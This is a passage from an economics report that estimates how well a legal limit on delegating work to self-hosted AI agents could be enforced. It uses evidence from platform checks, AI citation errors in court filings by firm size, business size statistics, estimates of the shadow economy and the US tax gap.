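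Suppose a self-hosted agent writes market reports and sells 200 a month to other agents for $10 each, paid in stablecoins. It spends $500 of the $2,000 on data and computing, also in stablecoins, so that money never passes through a bank. But its owner needs dollars for rent, so he converts the other $1,500 through a licensed exchange that has verified his identity. Even before he converts it, the firms that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet.

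None of these companies can see the reports, though. The exchange knows that $1,500 arrived and whose it is, but not whether a person decided what the reports would say. Conversion would therefore add almost nothing to g unless the government told exchanges to refuse money from agents and wallets somehow showed which payments came from agents.

Agents' stablecoin payments are hard to measure, even though public ledgers record the size of every transfer. A wallet address doesn't show whether a person, a fixed script or an AI agent signed the payment, and a transfer between two wallets with the same owner looks just like a sale. Any total for "agent payments" either relies on guesses about which wallets belong to agents or counts every payment in a format designed for them, including tests. Neither kind of total measures value added, and the estimate doesn't use either.

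### What forecasts of agent shopping count

Investors' forecasts are larger and even less suitable. AdExchanger cites a 2025 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicts that agentic shopping could make up 10% to 20% of US e-commerce by 2030. This share of online sales includes goods that people would have bought anyway and purchases through company-run agents like Muse, which a government could order to stop.

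If a customer's agent chooses a $100 pair of shoes that cost the shop $60, the forecast counts the full $100, although the shop adds at most $40 of value. The agent adds nothing to GDP, because choosing your own shoes is unpaid. Handing that choice to an agent also would not clearly break the limit assumed in this estimate, which covers work that goes to customers. R depends on how much of the shop's $40 comes from pricing, writing listings and answering messages, and the forecast contains no information about that.

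### New York's rule for short-term rentals

New York City offers a precedent for governments that want platforms to enforce a limit. In September 2023, the city began enforcing Local Law 18, which requires anyone who rents out a home for less than 30 days to register with the city. Booking sites such as Airbnb may not process payments for unregistered rentals. For most flats, the host must live there, be present during the stay, and have no more than two guests. Many hosts could not register because they could not meet those conditions.

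Inside Airbnb, a project that collects the site's public listings, counted about 22,000 short-term listings in New York City in early August 2023 and about 7,000 a month later, when enforcement began. By October there were roughly 3,000, more than 85% fewer than in August. Hosts had been breaking the city's older rules for years, and listings fell when the company that handled the payments had to check that hosts were complying.

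Much of the supply moved elsewhere. Listings for stays of 30 days or more rose by about 11,000 in the same month that short-term listings fell by about 15,000. Many of these were probably the same flats with a longer minimum stay, which the law allows. Journalists also found hosts offering short stays through Facebook and Craigslist, which do not process the bookings. No reliable count of those stays exists, so the 85% figure is an upper limit on how much short-term letting the law stopped. It also measures listings, not nights sold, and some of the listings that disappeared may have had few guests.

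The comparison with a delegation limit holds best for the platforms' duty to check transactions. A few large platforms can block most unlawful transactions within weeks if the government tells them exactly what to check. Airbnb had to compare a registration number with a city database. A marketplace would have no such number to show that a person made a decision. The nearest equivalent would be a seller's declaration that a person approves each listing, and the camera restorer could tick that box and carry on as before. Neighbours could report a New York host who lied about living in a flat, and inspectors could visit the address, but no neighbour would see whether a person had set a price.

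Some sellers also lose more than others by leaving a platform. A host who moves from Airbnb to Craigslist loses reviews, insurance and a steady flow of tourists. Camera sellers who leave a marketplace face a similar loss. But a designer with five regular clients doesn't need a platform to find them, so a strict rule for freelance sites might just lead her to invoice them by email.

### Estimates for four kinds of business

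The figures below assume that the government orders marketplaces, booking systems, advertising platforms and card networks to require a human decision. Each g combines the share of local agents' potential work that goes through such a platform with the share of that work the platform could effectively check. For the rest of the work, the calculation uses 5% to allow for audits and customers who ask questions. All the inputs are judgements, because no government has given platforms this duty.

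| Business | Work that goes through a platform | Effectively checked there | Working figure for g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 30% | 50% | 20% | 5% to 40% |
| Travel | 50% | 75% | 40% | 20% to 65% |
| Advertising | 40% | 65% | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Freelance services | 20% | 25% | 10% | 0% to 20% |

In retail, for instance, 30% times 50% gives 15%, and 5% of the remaining 70% adds 3.5%. The total is 18.5%, which the table rounds to 20%. Software can do the work counted here, such as ordering stock, setting prices and replying to customers. Shops with their own websites do most of it without a marketplace, and their suppliers have no reason to ask who placed an order for 40 pairs of shoes.

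Travel has the highest figure because a travel agency can't book a seat or room without the airline's or hotel's system. A ticket also names a real passenger, whom the airline could ask to confirm the booking. Planning an itinerary doesn't require these systems, and a traveller who reads the plan and then books the trip himself still makes the decision.

Advertising depends on a few very large sellers of space. Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* ranks Amazon third among them, with advertising revenue approaching $20 billion a quarter. An advertiser's self-hosted agent has to bid through these sellers' systems, which record each change to a campaign under the advertiser's account. But the sellers are automating the work themselves. Amazon's new tools let an advertiser set goals and a budget and leave the targeting and allocation to Amazon.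 Unless a limit on delegation stopped this automation, advertisers would have little reason to run their own agents. Writing the advertisements and planning the campaign happen outside the platforms, which keeps g well below the level for trading securities.

Freelance work has the weakest checks on delegation. A platform that connects clients with translators or designers sees only that a file was delivered and the client accepted it. It could require screen recordings, but a freelancer can run an agent on one computer and retype its output on another. After the first job, the client and freelancer can also deal directly and avoid the platform's fee.

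## Law firms, firm size and the output of small producers

The term v is the share of reachable output made by producers who would break a legal limit on delegation. A natural first guess is that these producers are small firms, since a large company has lawyers, a reputation and employees who might report it, while a sole trader has nobody in the business to report her. If only small firms broke the limit, v could not exceed their share of reachable output. Court filings allow a partial test of this guess, because judges publish decisions about lawyers who file an AI's work without checking it.

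### False citations in court filings

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and whoever signs a filing is responsible for what it says. Language models sometimes invent decisions or quotations, an error known as hallucination. A lawyer who looked up an invented case would discover the error, so a false citation is good evidence that the lawyer signed without checking.

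Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, of which 1,264 date from 2026. In June it held 1,600, from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Not all of these filings cite invented cases. In 933 of the 2,203, according to Demir, the filing cited a real authority for something it does not support.

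Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These numbers don't measure what proportion of lawyers file unchecked work. The database leaves out cases where the court mentions AI only in passing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, adds that many false citations probably go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the legal databases where Charlotin could find them.

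Many briefs that lawyers file unread contain no invented cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 78% chance of containing no false ones at the GPT-4o rate and a 26% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. If models improved, entries in the database could fall even if lawyers read no more carefully.

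Courts could check citations automatically, but the tools need human review. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with access to legal search, found 84.4% of the errors they planted. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong, so a clerk would still have to look up every case it flagged.

### Which lawyers file them

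The best published breakdown by firm size is in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, took the 114 American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She identified 129 firms or government offices from court records and found their sizes on their websites and in legal directories. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for instance from a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith". Solo lawyers made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers made up 39.5%.

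Those percentages mean little unless we know where lawyers work. Carson and Park's *The Lawyer Statistical Report* counts 690,988 American lawyers in private practice in 2005. The table leaves out Pfefferkorn's two government offices and compares the other 127 with these older counts. The size bands differ slightly, because Pfefferkorn's small firms have up to 25 lawyers and Carson and Park's have up to 20.

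| Firm size | Firms with false filings | Share of those firms | Share of private-practice lawyers, 2005 | Incidents per 100,000 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 51% | 49% | 19 |
| 2 to 20 or 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% | 25% | 29 |
| Up to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% | 10% | 6 |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 6% | 16% | 6 |

Solo lawyers appear about as often as expected from their numbers, firms with a few lawyers more often, and large firms much less often. The third row's rate is the least reliable, because moving all firms of 21 to 50 lawyers into the second row would raise it from 6 to 15 and lower the second row's rate from 29 to 23.

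The 2005 figures are old. Firms with more than 100 lawyers employed 7% of law-firm lawyers in 1980 and 33% in 2005. If that growth continued, large firms are even more under-represented in the court cases than the table suggests. Solo lawyers may also be less common now. The State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019), based on 93,200 responses, found that 21% of the state's active lawyers worked alone and 37% worked in law firms. Solo lawyers therefore made up 36% of private practice in California, and against that base they would be over-represented in the court cases by about 40%.

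Counting firms instead of lawyers reverses the result. In 2005 the country had only 411 firms with more than 100 lawyers, so seven incidents would involve 1.7% of them, compared with about 0.1% of firms with 2 to 20 lawyers. Larger firms have more people who might skip a check. The rate per lawyer is the better guide to v, since output depends more on the number of lawyers than on the number of firms.

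### Whether large firms break rules less or are caught less

Large firms don't seem to avoid false citations by avoiding AI. In a survey by Clio, cited by the blog Smart Legal AI (2026), 93% of mid-sized firms reported using AI, compared with 71% of solo lawyers. Clio sells software to law firms and its survey doesn't cover the largest ones, but the results don't suggest that small firms use AI more.

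Part of the gap comes from differences in the work firms do. Large firms make fewer court filings per lawyer because many of their lawyers negotiate mergers or write contracts and never file anything in court, and several of their litigators may work on one brief. The mix of clients matters too, since 56% of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample involved the plaintiff's lawyers and 31% the defendant's.

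Uneven detection probably skews the comparison in both directions. A large firm's opponent is often another large firm that can pay someone to look up every citation, which would make large firms' errors easier to catch. The state trial courts missing from the database handle much of the everyday work of small practices, such as evictions and divorces, which would hide small firms' errors. If both are true, the real gap in court filings is wider than the table shows. Outside court, however, nobody publishes a decision when a firm sends a client advice it hasn't read, so a large firm with more advisory work could have more hidden breaches.

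Internal rules help but do not prevent every failure. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors in a filing, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Some were invented passages attributed to real cases, and the firm blamed others on clerical mistakes. The Small Firm Brief (2026), a newsletter, reports that the firm already had an AI policy, two compulsory training modules and a written instruction to verify everything. At the end of 2025 a court in Cook County, Illinois, found fourteen misrepresented legal propositions in a large firm's brief, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). The court ordered the firm to pay $49,500 of the other side's legal fees and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000.

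Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' entries, and the median payment was $3,000 among the 158 entries that recorded a payment. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of false filings has kept growing despite sanctions. Being caught does not always change a lawyer's habits. The Small Firm Brief describes a Pennsylvania solo practitioner whom the same judge sanctioned twice within 12 months.

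On this evidence, lawyers in large firms file unchecked AI work at a fifth to a third of the rate of lawyers in solo and small practices. The estimate uses a rough assumption that large producers would break a delegation limit a quarter as often as small ones. The figure comes from one profession and one type of error, and few of these lawyers would need to host a model themselves. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that name a tool, half involved ChatGPT, and most of the rest involved other products that companies host, such as Westlaw and Claude. The filings show how readily lawyers skip a review that the law expects of them, which is only part of v.

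### Most firms are small, but most output is not

In law, too, the number of small producers is a poor measure of their output. Solo lawyers made up almost half of private practice in 2005, but businesses and other organisations pay for most legal work. The State Bar of California's *2024 Legal Market Landscape Report* (2024) notes that an earlier edition attributed three-quarters of law firms' receipts to organisational clients, and that lawyers serving individuals were struggling financially.

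The US economy as a whole follows the same pattern. The Census Bureau counted about 6.3 million firms with employees in 2021 in its Statistics of US Businesses. About 89% of them had fewer than 20 employees, but these firms employed only about 16% of the workers covered. Firms with at least 500 employees made up 0.3% of the total and employed about 54% of the workers.

More than four in five American businesses have no employees. The bureau's Nonemployer Statistics counted nearly 30 million of them in 2022, including drivers, consultants, landlords and people with a side business. Their combined sales were about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $57,000 each. That total equals only about 6.5% of GDP, and their value added is lower still.

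Kobe and Schwinn (2018) estimated value added directly in *Small Business GDP*, a study for the US Small Business Administration. They found that businesses with fewer than 500 workers, including those with none, produced 43.5% of output in 2014, down from 48.0% in 1998. A business with 499 workers is hardly small in the everyday sense, and it probably has a personnel department and someone who keeps up with new regulations.

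Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses narrower bands. The table gives rounded figures for the EU's business economy in the early 2020s.

| Number of people employed | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 94% | 30% | 19% |
| 10 to 49 | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 0.8% | 15% | 17% |
| 250 or more | 0.2% | 35% | 47% |

European firms with fewer than ten people employ 30% of workers but produce 19% of value added. If all of them ignored a limit on delegation, at most a fifth of business output would escape it, and checkpoints and the limits of local models would reduce that share.

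The share of American employees who work for firms with fewer than 500 people varies widely by industry. The next table shows these shares from Census data, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Industry | Employees in firms with fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|
| Construction | 80% |
| Accommodation and food | 60% |
| Professional and technical services | 55% |
| Health care | 45% |
| Retail | 35% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% |
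| Information, including software publishing | 25% |

Small firms dominate physical, local work such as building and catering, but self-hosted agents can do little of it. Agents can do much more of the work in information and finance, where large firms dominate. Professional services, which include lawyers, accountants, architects and consultants, have many small firms and a lot of desk work, and few of their tasks have to pass a checkpoint. If firm size predicts rule-breaking, self-hosted agents would make the most difference in professional services.

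### AI use by firm size

A firm has to use an agent to break a limit with it, and small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 17% of firms with 10 to 49 workers used some form of AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized firms and 55% of those with 250 or more. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, which are the great majority of all firms.

The US Census Bureau does include them in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the survey's first results, for the winter of 2023 to 2024, about 5% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. The largest firms reported the most use, but firms with one to four employees reported more than somewhat larger firms. An owner with two employees can start using an AI tool the day she hears about it, whereas people in a firm of 40 may need to agree on it first. Both surveys count any use of AI,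 from a company chatbot to an agent that acts alone.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published figures in 2026 that relate more closely to self-hosting. According to Business Standard, it surveyed more than 1,410 developers and asked whether organisations that had begun using AI had put it into production, meaning regular use rather than a trial.

| Company size | Open models | Closed models |
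|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 employees | 53% | 54% |
| More than 1,000 employees | 57% | 73% |

Small companies do equally well with open and closed models. Large companies do much better with closed ones, which Mozilla says is because they can buy support and managed infrastructure from vendors, while fewer such services exist for open models. An order that stopped closed models from working unsupervised would therefore harm a small company less than a large one. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but this finding is unfavourable to open models, so bias towards them is less of a worry. The four-point rise for open models could easily be chance, because if a size group had 350 respondents, its margin of error would be about five points either way.

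The 53% still overstates how often a small firm could set up an illegal agent. Mozilla counts open models hosted by other companies, so the figure covers more than self-hosting. Its report also found that projects with an established vendor's support reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house. A firm hiding its use of AI from the government would not want a vendor to know about it and would have to work without one, so the 33% is probably the better estimate.

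### How firms react to a size exemption

Governments often exempt small firms from rules that would be expensive for them, and a delegation limit might exempt them too. French labour law shows how firms respond to such exemptions. A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and negotiate a formal plan before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using records of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

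In the model, managers differ in ability, and the best run the largest firms. Without a threshold, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. If the law raises the cost of labour from the 50th employee on, some managers who would have hired 52 or 55 people stop at 49. Much larger firms pay the extra cost and hire somewhat fewer people than they otherwise would. There should then be too many firms just below the threshold, too few just above it, and slightly fewer large firms than the smooth curve predicts. Researchers can estimate the extra cost from the size of these three distortions.

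In one year the economists counted roughly 400 French manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees and 160 with exactly 50. They estimated that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall much, as in France, and 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment, because firms that cannot lower wages hire fewer people.

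Some firms with 50 or more employees may have reported 49. In a study for the French statistics office, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the break was much smaller in social security records than in tax returns, where firms state their own size. If firms misreported their size, part of the apparent economic loss did not happen, but some firms broke the rules to stay exempt. Since 2020, French firms have had to exceed a threshold for five years in a row before most duties apply, which makes both staying small and underreporting less urgent.

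A French manager who stayed at 49 employees gave up the output that more workers would have produced. If firms with fewer than 50 employees were similarly exempt from a delegation limit, a manager could still use AI agents to keep growing without hiring anyone, so the threshold would reward firms for replacing people with agents. Lawmakers could set the threshold by sales instead, but firms can split themselves into subsidiaries to stay under either threshold.

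An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 workers would put about 36% of EU business output outside the limit, by Eurostat's figures. This output would not count towards E, because exempt firms would break no law and could use the best closed models. But AI companies would have to work out which customers were exempt, and a firm with 200 workers might open an account in the name of a smaller subsidiary. The sector estimate assumes no exemption.

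### Employees who use AI against company policy

Even a large firm that intends to comply depends on thousands of employees doing so. The business software company Salesforce and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 full-time workers in 14 countries in late 2023. About 28% used generative AI at work. Of those users, 55% had used tools their employer had not approved, and 40% had used tools their employer had banned.

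Among all workers in the survey, including those who did not use AI, about 15% had used an unapproved tool and 11% a banned one. The 11% is better evidence of people knowingly breaking a rule, because many employers had no list of approved tools in 2023 and a lot of unapproved use was harmless.

A more recent survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot. About 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. KPMG benefits from such findings because it advises companies on managing AI, but the survey's scale and the Melbourne academics' involvement are good reasons to take the result seriously.

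Neither survey measured whether employees let AI make a decision without checking it. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a banned chatbot, reads the suggested reply and rewrites it has broken company policy but not a delegation limit. Both surveys also count anyone who broke a rule at least once, whether twice in a year or every day, so they are a poor measure of how much of people's work was involved.

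Large firms also have controls that a sole trader lacks. Their IT departments can block websites and stop employees from installing software, and an ordinary office laptop is too weak for the best local models. An employee could run an agent on a computer at home, but moving customer records to it is a serious breach and could get the employee fired. The surveys make it implausible that v is zero for large firms, but they do not show that large firms break rules as often as small ones.

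### Output under different size cut-offs

Census data do not give value added by firm size, so the shares below are approximate. The calculation assigns 5% of output to businesses without employees, which is their sales as a share of GDP less an allowance for purchases. Firms with fewer than 20, 100 and 500 employees have about 16%, 32% and 46% of employees. The calculation reduces each of these shares by 15%, because small firms generally pay less and produce less per worker, and applies the result to the other 95% of output. Adding the 5% for businesses without employees gives 42% at the 500-employee cut-off, close to the 43.5% that Kobe and Schwinn estimated.

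The table then assumes that rule-breakers make 30% of the output of firms below the cut-off. The 30% is only an illustration, and real compliance rates depend heavily on how easily the authorities can see the work. The last column assumes that larger firms break the limit a quarter as often, as the court filings suggest.

| Firms below the cut-off | Share of output | v if all larger firms comply | v if larger firms break the limit a quarter as often |
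|---|---|---|---|
| No employees | 5% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Fewer than 20 employees | 18% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 100 employees | 31% | 9% | 14% |
| Fewer than 500 employees | 42% | 13% | 17% |

If every larger firm complies, v depends almost entirely on the cut-off used to define a small firm, and it varies more than eightfold between the first and last rows. If larger firms sometimes break the limit, v varies only from 9% to 17%. With a cut-off of 20 employees, larger firms would produce slightly more than half of the rule-breaking output, even though they break the limit a quarter as often as small firms, because they produce 82% of all output.

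These shares describe the whole economy, but v covers only the reachable part of it. Small firms employ 80% of construction workers, but construction has little work for agents, so these firms add less to v than their share of employment suggests. In the information sector, three-quarters of employees work for firms with at least 500 people, and v there depends mainly on whether those firms comply.

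## The informal economy and the tax gap as evidence of rule-breaking

The 30% breach rate for small firms in the last calculation was an illustration. Court filings suggest which lawyers skip checks more often but not how much work goes unchecked, so they can't replace that figure. Taxes offer better evidence because a tax law, like a delegation limit, applies to millions of small producers whose daily work no official watches, and economists have spent decades measuring how often people break it. Some estimate the size of the informal economy, which is production that people hide from tax, labour or regulatory authorities. Others use audits of tax returns, which come closer to measuring v because they separate income that somebody else reports from income that only the earner knows about.

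### How economists measure hidden production

The best-known international figures come from a statistical model called MIMIC, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the informal economy as a quantity that nobody can observe but that has observable causes, such as high taxes, and observable effects, such as heavy use of cash. In simplified form,

H = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + error

y = d × H + error

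where H is the hidden quantity, each x is a cause, and each effect y has its own equation of the second kind. A computer finds the values of c and d that best fit how causes and effects move together across countries and years. Researchers can then put a country's tax burden and other causes into the first equation and get an index of its informal economy.

The index has no units. It might show that a country's informal economy shrank by a tenth over ten years, but not whether it went from 20% of GDP to 18% or from 30% to 27%. Researchers have to take the level in one base year from another study, and an error in that figure carries through to every other year.

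Medina and Schneider (2019), in *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy*, applied a version of the model to 157 countries and estimated that the informal economy averaged 30.9% of official GDP between 1991 and 2017, ranging from 6.4% in Switzerland to 62.9% in Bolivia. They aimed to measure concealed legal work, excluding crime and do-it-yourself work at home, but they acknowledge in a footnote that methods of this kind usually capture crime too, since drug dealers also use cash.

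Other researchers look for a single physical or financial trace of hidden production. Kaufmann and Kaliberda proposed electricity in 1996, because a country's power use tends to grow about as fast as its total output. If power use grows by 5% and official GDP by 2%, their method attributes the three-point difference to hidden production. Medina and Schneider object that many hidden services, such as cleaning or childcare, use little electricity, and that the link between power use and output varies between countries and over time.

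The consultancy EY instead estimates how much of a country's demand for cash comes from factors that push people into hidden work, such as tax rates and unemployment. EY's *Shadow economy exposed* (2025) covers 131 countries and puts the informal economy at 11.8% of world GDP in 2023. Cash methods miss hidden work that customers pay for in other ways, though EY adds a small allowance for activity that involves no money.

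The most direct way to measure the informal economy is to ask business owners and managers about it. *Shadow Economy Index for the Baltic Countries*, by Sauka and Putniņš, reports on telephone interviews in 2026 with 1,513 company owners and managers in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. They estimated how much profit companies conceal, how many employees work without a contract, and how much of employees' wages companies pay off the books. The index combines their answers into a percentage of GDP. Managers know more about these practices than statisticians do, but they may not admit to them, and the index covers only registered companies. According to a separate estimate for the same year, unregistered businesses supply another 9% to 11% of goods and services.

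| Source | Method | What the figure covers | Informal economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and Schneider | MIMIC | Average of 157 countries, 1991 to 2017 | 30.9% |
| EY | Demand for cash | Average of 131 countries, 2023 | 19.3% |
| EY | Demand for cash | Share of world GDP, 2023 | 11.8% |
| Sauka and Putniņš | Survey of managers | Latvia, 2025 | 21.8% |
| Sauka and Putniņš | Survey of managers | Lithuania, 2025 | 23.6% |
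| Sauka and Putniņš | Survey of managers | Estonia, 2025 | 20.8% |

The Baltic figures have margins of error of two to two and a half points, so the order of the three countries is uncertain.

### Why a country average is so much higher than a share of world GDP

An unweighted average of countries' informal shares gives Bolivia as much weight as the United States. If a rich country produces $900 billion, 10% of it informally, and a poor one produces $100 billion, 40% of it informally, the average of the two percentages is 25%. But their combined informal output is $130 billion out of $1,000 billion, or 13%. Informal economies tend to be largest relative to GDP in poor countries, which have small GDPs, so the unweighted average is well above the informal share of total output.

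Weighting lowers EY's average from 19.3% to 11.8%, which accounts for 7.5 of the about 19 points between EY's figure and Medina and Schneider's. The remaining 11.6 points come from different methods, countries and years. The years matter because informal economies have shrunk. Medina and Schneider find an average decline of 6.8 points between 1991 and 2017, and EY's unweighted average was 26.1% in 2000.

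Medina and Schneider put the US informal economy at 7.6% of GDP on average, and EY's 2023 figures for North America and most of Europe lie between 5.0% and 8.2%, so neither global number suits an estimate for the United States. The two methods give much closer estimates for rich countries than for the world as a whole.

### Breusch's case against MIMIC

The World Bank chapter *Database of informality measures* identifies three weaknesses of the standard MIMIC model. GDP per person appears among the causes and its growth among the effects, so the model partly explains GDP with GDP. The results depend on a base-year estimate from another study. The coefficients also change when researchers choose different variables, countries or years. The chapter adds, citing Breusch (2005), that these choices can expose the estimates to charges of manipulation.

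Breusch examined three published applications of MIMIC and concluded that the method was subjective and pliable in practice, and unfit for the purpose. He did not claim that anyone had faked results, but objected that a researcher can transform the data in several defensible ways, each producing a different estimate of the informal economy, and then pick a base year that makes the answer look sensible.

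Medina and Schneider answer the first objection by replacing GDP with satellite measurements of how bright a country's lights are at night. They answer doubts about accuracy by comparing their results with estimates from the statistical offices of 23 countries, which look for gaps between different measures of national output. They report stable and similar results on both tests. Night lights remove the circularity, but the model still needs a base-year level from elsewhere, and the comparison covers only 23 of 157 countries. The World Bank still publishes MIMIC estimates for 160 economies, alongside estimates from a model of how households divide their labour between formal and informal work, which also needs a base year from another study.

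On balance, the critics have the stronger case about levels. A MIMIC estimate of 31% could be wrong by ten points, and the model would give no sign of the error. This matters less for the United States, where a cash-based method gives a similar result. A bigger problem is that even a perfect measure of the informal economy would not equal v, because the size of the informal economy depends on the kind of work a country does as well as on people's willingness to break rules.

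### Bricklayers and cash wages

In Latvia, Sauka and Putniņš find the largest hidden share in construction (29.5%), followed by retail (24.5%), services (22.3%), manufacturing (19.2%) and wholesale (15.6%). Smaller and younger firms conceal more than larger and older ones in all three countries.

Self-hosted agents have little to offer the builders at the top of this list. An agent can price a job, order the bricks and write the invoice, but most of what the customer pays for is work on the site. Wholesale has the lowest hidden share of the five, yet much of it consists of taking orders, setting prices and chasing payments, which software can do. A likely reason for the low share is that wholesalers sell to other businesses, which keep the invoices for their own tax returns. Using hidden production to predict where agents would escape a delegation limit would therefore mostly pick out the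 wrong sectors.

How firms hide production supports the same conclusion. "Envelope wages", the undeclared part of a salary that an employer pays in cash, made up 47.1% of Latvia's informal economy in 2025. Another 27.4% came from employees whom firms did not register. An agent needs no wage or employment contract, so neither practice applies when software does the work. Only the remaining quarter, unreported business income, resembles what a producer with an agent might conceal. Counting only that income, the informal economy is 5.6% of GDP in Latvia, 6.6% in Estonia and 8.4% in Lithuania.

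EY divides the cash part of the informal economy by motive. In the committed part, sellers and buyers intend to hide the deal. In the part EY calls passive, the seller leaves a sale off the books only because the customer happened to pay cash, and would have declared a card payment. EY finds that the committed part is usually the smaller one in developed countries. It is also the better comparison for self-hosted agents, because a producer has to deliberately buy a suitable machine, install a model and connect it to the business.

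### Tax returns and who else knows the income

The most useful evidence on v is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimate of the "tax gap", the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) put the gap at $696 billion, so Americans paid about 85% of what they owed voluntarily and on time. Late payments and enforcement should recover $90 billion of the gap, leaving $606 billion.

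The overall rate combines types of income with very different rates. Under third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer sends information to the tax authority, as employers do about wages. Employers also withhold tax before paying workers. The table gives the share of income that taxpayers misreport with and without these two safeguards.

| What the IRS learns from others | Typical income | Share of income misreported | Tax lost, 2022 |
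|---|---|---|---|
| Employer reports the income and withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Payer reports nearly all the income but withholds nothing | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, farm income, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

Another $71 billion comes from income that third parties report only in part, mainly partnership profits and capital gains. Sole traders outside farming account for $117 billion of the total in the last row.

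The same people often appear in more than one row. A teacher who reports her salary to the dollar may leave out what she earns from private lessons. This makes it hard to attribute the pattern to greater honesty among wage earners, who may just have no chance to cheat.

The 55% is a share of income rather than of people, which suits v, but for sole traders that income is profit, so the share of output they conceal is lower than 55%. A decorator with $100,000 in sales and $60,000 in costs, for example, should report $40,000 in profit. If she reports $18,000, she has misreported 55% of her profit, but she could do that by hiding 22% of her sales. She could also declare every sale and invent $22,000 of expenses, which would hide no output.

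Some of the misreporting is also accidental. Sole traders lose receipts and misunderstand deductions, and the IRS figure includes these mistakes as well as deliberate evasion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has tried to isolate the deliberate part. Its *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the government $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or 2% to 6% of the tax people owe. That equals 17% to 44% of the tax gap, although the two estimates don't cover exactly the same things. Applying those proportions to the 55% would mean that people deliberately misreport 9% to 24% of this type of income. Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS, thinks GAO's estimate is too high because its definition of fraud includes ordinary errors, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* (2026).

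Deliberate evasion is the right comparison because running an agent in secret is hard to do by accident. However, fraud probably makes up a larger share of the tax gap among sole traders, whose income no third party reports, than across the whole tax system, where 14% of the gap is tax that people declared but did not pay on time. The 9% to 24% range may therefore be too low.

The IRS projected all these rates forward to 2022 from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, assuming that behaviour had not changed. The steady 85% compliance rate therefore does not show whether Americans have become more or less honest. Auditors also miss some evasion, and the IRS corrects for that with a statistical model that adds uncertainty. Barry Johnson, the IRS's chief data officer when it produced the 2022 figures, notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency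 has delayed an update due in autumn 2025. The 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

### An audit experiment in Denmark

Comparing income types within one country leaves room for doubt, because people who want to hide income may choose to become sole traders. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) helps address this doubt with an experiment, run with the Danish tax authority, on a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 income of half of them, whether or not their returns looked suspicious, and did not audit the other half.

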